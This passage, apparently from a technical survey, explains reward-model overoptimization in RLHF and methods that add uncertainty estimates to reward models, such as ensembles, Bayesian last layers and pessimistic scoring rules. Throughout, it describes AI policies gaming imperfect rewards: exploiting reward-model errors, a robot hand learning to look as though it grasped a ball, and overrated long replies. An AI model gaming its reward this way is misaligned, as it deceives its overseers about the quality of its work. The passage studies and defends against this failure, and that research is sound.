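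Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Here that value is zero, so the loss is modest. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility can end up below any given level. The result holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The theorem assumes that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can make this true, because each further gain in ad revenue is worth less to the designer and requires a larger sacrifice.

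The robot in this model isn't uncertain about anything, so the theorem is an argument against leaving an incomplete objective fixed. One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. That is difficult when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them. Alternatively, a person can inspect the results at regular intervals and revise the proxy or switch the robot off. In the example, she would let the system pursue revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop it.

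Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such supervision can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining supervision with the rule about omitted attributes leads to the best possible state. For supervision to prevent overoptimization in this model, the person has to know which attributes matter most to her at each point, and the robot has to let her change its objective.

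### Whether a cautious planner does anything useful

If the robot might waste resources, the guarantee no longer holds. A recommender, for example, could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue. The person's strategy with the best worst-case outcome is then to switch it off immediately, which yields zero utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising".

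Worst-case planners have the same problem. The unfamiliar terrain in Alice's world could have been something valuable, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". In the numerical example, it would take the detour worth 7 even if the direct route was really worth 13. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) calls this "blindness to success" and reports that a similar planner accepted much smaller rewards in exchange for safety while it was still learning. If the posterior is broad enough, almost any useful action will score badly under some reward function.

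A developer can make the rule less extreme. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) balances expected reward against *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. In the lava example, the worst third is the single sample worth 3. If expected reward and the worst third count equally, the direct route scores 5.5 and the robot takes the detour. If the worst third counts for 10%, the direct route scores 7.5 and the robot drives through the lava. The posterior can't determine the right balance, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

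The choice of reference point can also help. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the robot compares its performance with a human demonstrator's. It imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward and tries to do better where it is confident. A cautious robot therefore copies competent behavior when it might otherwise have done nothing.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) use a mentor differently. Their idealized agent has a probability distribution over models of the world, including the rewards it will receive. It considers only the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds $\beta$ (a third use of the symbol). If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and $\beta = 0.95$, the agent plans for the worst of the first three and ignores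 the fourth. It tends to hand the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world, and the agent is generally impossible to compute in practice. Shah also notes that a $\beta$ high enough to inspire confidence in the agent's safety might make it useless, because it would always defer to the mentor.

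Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main solution to be asking the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea, using a flight-booking assistant as an example. Alice adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the right flight from a training set, but she forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Her proxy shows which flight she liked best but little about how she would rank the rest. So the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight.

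In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, an agent that asked the designer small questions like this made better choices in new environments, after as few as five questions, than one using ordinary inverse reward design. The agent maximized its average reward estimate and used no worst-case rule, so the improvement came entirely from the simulated designer's answers.

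## The case for training against a single reward model

RLHF also depends on people answering small questions, but practitioners fit a single reward model to the answers and deal with that model's errors from outside. They limit how far the policy can move, stop training early, use a larger reward model, or collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs.

The first argument for training against a single reward model is cost. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. The agents needed far more practice than anyone could watch, so a learned reward function scored their behavior, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. For an Atari game, a day of computing cost about $25, and 5,000 labels would have cost about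 $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that asking fewer questions would save little more. This weakens one argument for tracking uncertainty, which is that it lets an AI ask better questions.

A single reward model is also fairly easy to audit. Developers can test it on held-out comparisons, plot its scores during training, and read the responses it scores highest. An audit of this kind showed that Stiennon and colleagues' reward model undervalued shorter summaries. Developers could audit an ensemble the same way, but they would have to look for mistakes in several networks instead of one.

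Paul Christiano gave a more strategic argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defense of his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do sudden harm. But he thought researchers would learn more about these problems by building the basic system than by arguing about it in advance. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, would need the same machinery anyway. This is a good reason to start with a simple reward model, though it doesn't show that developers should stop there.

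### How language-model training lost the ensemble

The 2017 system used an ensemble, normally of three reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained each one on a different random resample of the comparisons, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to ask people about. They collected ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair was a better candidate if the three models gave one clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred than if all three gave it a 70% chance.

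The agent maximized the average of the three models' scores, so it never received this information about their disagreement. A clip that scored 3 under all three models gave it the same reward as a clip that scored 0, 3 and 6. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences, but their agent had no way to act on uncertainty about the reward.

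Choosing questions by disagreement also had mixed results, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation and said that, ideally, they would choose questions by how much they expected the answers to help. Shah's pie-baking robot uses that standard when it puts off asking about Martians.

Christiano tried RLHF on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't justify scaling it up. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first full language-model project in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained against one reward model and found that a policy allowed to move further from its starting point earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Stiennon and colleagues also trained "a reward model" in 2020 and used its output directly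 as the reward, as did Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. The change to a single reward model therefore came with the move to language models.

The reasons are harder to establish. Stiennon and colleagues' outline of their method describes a single model and doesn't discuss an ensemble. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters over one with 175 billion because it saved a lot of computation and training the larger one could be unstable. The extra computation probably counted against ensembles too, since scoring each response with five such models would mean running 30 billion parameters. An ensemble was also less useful to Stiennon and colleagues because they sent comparisons to people in large batches, while the 2017 system had chosen its questions continually during training.

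### How far developers can push one reward model

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 models in their gold-model experiments. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero, which let the policy drift away from its starting point.

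They measured the drift as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. The gold score rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted the curves well, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimization erodes it. Neither symbol has its earlier meaning, and their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The whole gain would disappear at $d = 5$, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n is difficult to push to complete failure.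 RL doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted results for up to 60,000. The RL formula can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models helped. In RL, the gold score peaked later and higher as the reward model grew, because $\beta$ shrank smoothly while $\alpha$ stayed about the same. If $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same data did not improve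 it.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one might have been expected to exploit the reward model more effectively. This is encouraging for practitioners, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. A pattern that held in that data, such as longer answers being better, may not hold for these responses. Random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. A response selected for scoring 2 points above average is then about 1 point above average on the gold score, because the other point is noise. Selecting for even higher scores would still improve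 the gold score on average.

### Early stopping and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found that the popular KL penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold model's score when they compared policies that had moved the same distance from their starting point. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

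Early stopping can prevent a lot of damage if developers know when to stop. They can't learn this from the reward model, because its score is still rising when quality peaks. In these experiments the gold model's scores showed where the peak was, but in practice developers need human evaluations or some other independent check.

Collecting new labels during training addresses the problem more directly, because it trains the reward model on responses that the policy has only recently learned to produce. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the beginning of training, some of their agents behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were very long.

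Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example with $\beta = 0.4$, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a peak of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up.

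None of these measures would catch the error that arises when labelers choose something other than what they want. The experiments leave out this error because the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. New labels from the same people, watching from the same camera angle, could reinforce that behavior.

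### What later tests found

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms* train a policy straight from the comparisons, so the reward function is only implicit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these methods too. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop overoptimization.

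Aouad and colleagues returned in September 2026 to the question of data. They studied a simplified world in which response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer has $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The improvement over the reference policy can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Either term can be the bottleneck. A policy that barely moves can't improve much, however good the reward model. But $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. The best that a policy can do is to pick the best relevant response among those, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$.

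If the improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the square-root-log curve fitted the peak gold scores closely. With the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left tests with human preferences and full policy training for future work.

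They advise increasing the KL budget as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. This gives developers a more principled way to decide how far to optimize, but it also implies that collecting more data is a slow way to make further optimization against a reward model safe.

### When the KL penalty can't contain the error

A normal distribution has *light tails*, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a reward model whose error has *heavy tails*, so that enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. It writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error, and proves that if $X$ has heavy tails, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

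Suppose the chance that the base model produces a response scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for large $t$. A new policy copies the base model except that it produces such responses with probability $10/t$. These responses score at least $t$, so they add about 10 or more to the average reward whatever $t$ is. Meanwhile the KL divergence shrinks:

| Threshold $t$ | Chance of an extreme response | KL divergence |
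|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 0.0024 |

If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0024 could raise its average by only about 0.07. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalty is tiny for a policy that behaves normally 9,999 times out of 10,000 and exploits an enormous error the other time. If true utility has light tails, such a policy is about as useful as the base model, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

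They also prove a result in favor of the KL penalty. If error and utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true utility grow without bound.

Because the shape of the error matters, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 from the base model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, so the penalty would easily outweigh the gain. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out larger errors.

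The light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues still saw overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility aren't independent. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but it makes errors only on responses of middling quality. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses that the model overrates, and pushing the score higher eventually brings no benefit, even though the errors have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain RLHF's success.

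The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. A commenter on their forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, argued that a policy would normally have to try the extreme responses during training in order to learn them, and that rewards that large should be easy to spot as outliers. This is a strong point in favor of auditing. The post had called such a policy impossible to detect from its behavior, and was changed in response to call it difficult. The remaining worry was that future training methods might be too opaque for developers to see the outliers. Participants also considered whether a reward model as capable as the policy, and updated continually, might keep its errors small enough to avoid the problem.

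Developers could also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail but can create a new error if the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Developers could instead replace KL with a stricter measure of distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a generalization of KL, puts a limit on reward inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Within that limit, a policy could still get a modest reward for the wrong reasons.

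### What developers optimize now

Aouad and colleagues still describe training after pretraining as typically learning a reward model, explicitly or implicitly. For some tasks, though, developers have replaced the learned score with a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking a mathematical answer or running code against tests. In its 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy might exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them would take extra resources. It still used reward models for general requests, where no program could check the answer.

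Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists rewards from code execution and from correct mathematical answers alongside *weight-averaged* reward models. Ramé and colleagues introduced weight averaging for reward models in *WARM* (2024). They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, then averaged their weights into one network. The result takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, and in their summarization experiments a policy trained against it won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. Averaging also discards the disagreement among the fine-tuned models, because the policy trains only on the averaged network's score.

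A third kind of reward comes from a language model that judges responses against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes training the model with verifiable rewards and also having it compare its own responses using rubrics. Rubrics make the standard easier to inspect, though the judge can still misapply it.

None of these three reports describes giving the optimizer a measure of uncertainty along with the reward. That may matter little for a mathematical answer, but for open-ended requests the policy is still training on a point estimate, whether it comes from a reward model, an average of several or a judge with a rubric. Other developers disclose too little to show whether they do the same. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions using a sycophancy score as a reward signal but doesn't explain how the company combined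 that score with other rewards or whether it measured the score's uncertainty.

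## The case for adding uncertainty to the reward model

Some researchers would keep almost all of RLHF, including the reward model and the KL penalty, but have the reward model output both an estimated score for each response and a measure of how uncertain that score is. The policy would receive less reward when the uncertainty is high.

Gopalan (2024) made the case in a short talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*. Ten reward models that he and his student Debangshu Banerjee had trained independently gave noticeably different scores to a harmless answer about Superman. He suggested that the scores differed because training is random and can end in different places, and because there are few labels relative to the size of the networks. He also wasn't sure that people have anything like a preference model in their heads. That last doubt is about the Bradley–Terry model itself, so comparing ten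 networks that are all based on that model can't capture it. Gopalan proposes stopping the language model from moving far in directions where the reward model's scores are uncertain.

The KL penalty is less selective than an uncertainty penalty because it discourages any change from the reference policy, including changes that the labels strongly support. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that it can also fail on individual responses. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the reference policy gives a bad answer a probability of 2% and the current policy gives it 1%, the logarithm is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a small bonus. If the reward model also overrates the answer, nothing in the objective discourages it. An uncertainty penalty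 could discourage it if the reward model is uncertain enough about that answer.

### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) usually trained five. The models used the same data and differed only in the random seed, which affected the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

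Developers can also train each model on different data. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave each model its own random resample of the comparisons. A resample as large as the original set leaves out about 37% of its comparisons on average. Coste and colleagues avoided resampling because models trained on less data perform worse.

A third option is to vary the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles from their five separately pretrained language models, so the members already differed before any training on preference labels. Members that share a pretrained network are more likely to share its mistakes. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run scored that response higher than models from other runs did. But few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times.

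Several designs use less compute by sharing most of one network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attach three *heads* to a shared encoder. Each head is a final layer that turns the encoder's features into a score. Heads that receive the same features and labels may learn much the same thing, so *RewardUQ* adds a training term that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights.

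Zhai and colleagues use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) *adapters*. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as $W$. An ensemble can store $W$ once and keep a small adapter for each member.

Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and they suspected that the members were too similar. If all the members are identical, stacking their $A$ matrices produces a matrix with no higher rank than one member's. They therefore trained the stack to have a high *nuclear norm*, which stands in for rank and is easier to optimize. This makes the members' weights more diverse, although members with different weights could still overrate the same response.

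Another variant, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one network and scores each response several times, randomly switching off some of the features each time.

### A Bayesian last layer

A developer can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble, by keeping a posterior over the weights of the reward model's last layer. Let $z$ be the features that the network computes for a response, so that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In the version that *RewardUQ* uses, the uncertainty is

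$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses in each training comparison, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. A fuller version gives more weight to close comparisons. The uncertainty is low for a response whose features lie in directions the comparisons cover.

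Suppose length and accuracy, from the earlier example, are the only two features and $\lambda = 1$. Before any labels are collected, a response that is one unit above average on both has an uncertainty of 1.41, and so does a response that is one unit longer and one unit less accurate than average. After 100 comparisons in which the preferred response is always one unit longer and one unit more accurate, the uncertainty of the long, accurate response falls to 0.10, but that of the long, inaccurate one stays at 1.41. One more comparison, in which the preferred response is one unit more accurate but one unit shorter, reduces the uncertainty of the long, inaccurate response to 0.82.

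This works only because the network represents length and accuracy separately. If it had merged them into one feature, the formula would assign low uncertainty to the long, inaccurate response.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) use a similar formula but build the matrix from the features of each training response, without taking differences. Their version therefore measures how unfamiliar a response is. Assuming an infinitely wide network, they prove that a multiple of this quantity, plus a constant, bounds the reward model's error with high probability.

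### Modeling label noise instead

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric, meaning that it represents noise in the labels. Such a model could correctly give either of Lambert's goldfish poems a high variance even after ten thousand votes. Penalizing that variance would steer the policy away from responses that people disagree about, even if the reward model had plenty of data on them.

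Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, represent both kinds of uncertainty in one network. Each response has random features, which represent ambiguity in people's preferences. The last-layer weights are also random, to represent the model's uncertainty about how much each feature matters. Duan and colleagues also push most features and weights toward zero, hoping the model will ignore irrelevant cues such as length.

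A *quantile* reward model predicts chosen percentiles of the reward. Researchers agree little on which design is best. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its quantile model with 14 other ways of estimating uncertainty.

### The arbitrary constant in every score

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. This constant can differ between prompts and between models, so developers have to account for it before comparing the members of an ensemble.

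Such constants can change which response a worst-case rule chooses, as with the routes in inverse reward design. They also distort the variance. If one model scores a response 3 and another scores it 0, the variance is 2.25. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores for that prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but raises the variance to 12.25. A rule that averages the scores still ranks the responses in the same order, because the constant raises every response's average equally.

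Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term to the loss that each reward model minimizes:

$$\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

With a small positive $\eta$, this pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. A model that prefers one response by 2 points will tend to score the pair at about +1 and −1. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says developers often overlook it. Coste and colleagues don't describe such a step, so some of the variance they penalize may come from harmless differences in the constant. Their five models start from the same pretrained network, which may keep those differences small, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

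A related problem with a Bayesian last layer is that no number of comparisons can reduce the uncertainty about the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt. Such a feature is identical for both responses, so it cancels in $z_w - z_l$.

Another solution is to compare responses in pairs instead of scoring them individually. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a network that reads two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards. They argue that uncertainty about an individual Bradley–Terry score isn't clearly defined, because the scores are only determined up to an arbitrary constant.

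### Three ways to combine the scores

Once the members' scores are comparable, the developer has to turn them into one reward. Coste and colleagues tested three rules. For $k$ reward models $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, they are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

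WCO stands for worst-case optimization and UWO for uncertainty-weighted optimization. In UWO, $\lambda$ sets how heavily the rule penalizes the variance of the scores. It is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the last-layer formula. Both methods are forms of *pessimism*, meaning they score a response below its estimated reward because the estimate is uncertain.

The following example uses five reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that Coste and colleagues found worked best for best-of-n. Suppose the models disagree about response B and agree closely about A and C, but they all mistakenly give C a high score.

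| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum (WCO) | Variance | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −4 | 2.4 | −4 | 10.24 | −2.72 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.004 | 4.998 |

B scores higher than A under the mean, but lower under WCO and UWO. If the four high scores for B come from a flaw that the fifth model doesn't share, the pessimistic rules have avoided a bad response. Coste and colleagues make this argument for WCO, which needs only one member that doesn't overestimate the true reward. But the fifth model may be wrong instead, in which case the pessimistic rules have rejected a better response.

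All three rules select C over A and B. The models give C nearly the same score, so there is almost no variance to penalize, and C's lowest score is higher than any score for A or B. Eisenstein and colleagues show a real case in which every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user.

UWO depends on $\lambda$. In this example, any value above about 0.04 ranks A above B. With $\lambda = 1$, B would score −7.84, well below the lowest score from the five models. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from a single formula and criticize UWO for allowing scores below the models' lowest. They also point out that five scores give a poor estimate of variance, with a typical relative error of about 71%.

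Eisenstein et al. and Zhai et al. subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead. The standard deviation is in the same units as the reward, so doubling every score doubles the penalty, whereas it would quadruple the variance. Subtracting one standard deviation gives B a score of −0.8. Zhai et al. also compare each response's uncertainty with the average for responses seen so far, so that only unusually uncertain responses lose reward.

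Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, which ignores a single extreme score in either direction. The median would protect the policy from one model that scored a response far too high, but it would give B a score of 4 and rank B above A.

### Pessimism about a whole policy

WCO can use a different reward model for each response, which may be more pessimistic than necessary. Suppose there are two reward models and a policy that produces two responses equally often. One model scores the responses 4 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 4. WCO takes the lower score for each response, so the policy's average reward is 0. But each model on its own gives the policy an average of 2, so if either model is correct, WCO underestimates the policy.

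The adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues, AdvPO, looks for one reward function that would be worst for the policy as a whole. It searches over last-layer weights $\phi$ that remain plausible given the preference data:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

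The responses $y_{\text{ref}}$ are acceptable answers to the same prompts, written by people or by the language model before this stage of training. They work like the reference points in inverse reward design. The policy earns reward for improving on them under the worst plausible weights, and any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels.

AdvPO doesn't have to search for the worst weights at every step, because Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for them. The formula compares the average features of the policy's responses with those of the reference responses. The policy loses reward for responses that move its average further from the references in directions that the preference data hardly cover. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately.

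### Using uncertainty without a penalty

A developer can also use the uncertainty to filter doubtful responses out of the policy's training, or to choose which comparisons to send to human labelers. *RewardUQ* cites examples of both. UWO's penalty steers the policy away from B, but a labeling system would send B to labelers early, because their answer would show which of the five models to trust. Some methods do the opposite of pessimism and give the policy a bonus for exploring uncertain responses. Neither filtering nor labeling by disagreement would pick out C.

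Xu and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger judge. On a set of hard comparisons that test whether a model can ignore style, a leading reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, was right 78.9% of the time. But it is too slow to judge every response during training, so they send it only the pairs on which their own network is most uncertain.

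The network computes a gap $g$ between two responses and an uncertainty $u$ of at least 1, which grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. It divides $g$ by $u$. A gap of 2 would normally predict an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but with an uncertainty of 2 it predicts only 73%. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the judge decides the comparison. The training algorithm needs only the gaps between responses to the same prompt, so it can combine results from the network and the judge.

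Xu and colleagues use $u$ for this decision because it represents epistemic uncertainty. A small $g$ may mean that people are evenly divided, and a stronger judge probably can't help with that. In their tests, sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number at random.

### What the extra information costs

The cost of each method depends on how much of the network it duplicates. The table assumes five members for each kind of ensemble:

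| Method | Extra training | Work to score one response |
|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs | Five full networks |
| Different fine-tuning seeds or data | Five fine-tuning runs | Five full networks |
| LoRA adapters | Five small adapters | Five passes, with the main weights stored once |
| Separate heads | Five small heads | One full network and five heads |
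| Bayesian last layer | One pass over the data to build the matrix | One full network and a small matrix calculation |

With 4,096 features, the matrix calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, which is very little next to running a network with billions of parameters.

Coste and colleagues say their ensembles need relatively few resources compared with a larger reward model, which someone would first have to pretrain. Zhang and colleagues call the same approach impractical for large models because every member has to stay in memory and score every response during policy training. With a fixed amount of memory, a developer has to make each ensemble member smaller, which gives up some of the protection that Gao and colleagues found in larger reward models. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues therefore set three 3-billion-parameter models against a single 7-billion-parameter model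 with last-layer uncertainty.

Sharing an encoder avoids most of this extra computation. Ahmed and colleagues trained their three-headed model for one pass through the data, while each member of a full ensemble was trained for three. The two performed similarly on the gold reward model. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and they left larger models for future work.

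## When uncertainty about reward changes the best action

Assistance games and uncertainty penalties both start from a distribution over reward functions. But an agent with such a distribution still behaves exactly as if it had a single reward function whenever it maximizes expected reward and has nothing more to learn.

### Why the average is enough

Let $\bar r(x,y)$ be the average score that the posterior gives to response $y$. The expected reward of a policy is an average over reward functions and over responses, and the order of averaging makes no difference:

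$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it is the same on both sides. Since the two sides are equal for every policy, the same policy maximizes both.

In the earlier example, five reward models gave response B scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −4. If the models are equally plausible, B's expected reward is 2.4, and the agent will treat it exactly like a response it knows to be worth 2.4. So it will prefer B to A, which is worth 2.0. The 2017 agent trained on the average of three reward models, which is what an expected-reward maximizer should do if those three models were equally likely and the only possibilities.

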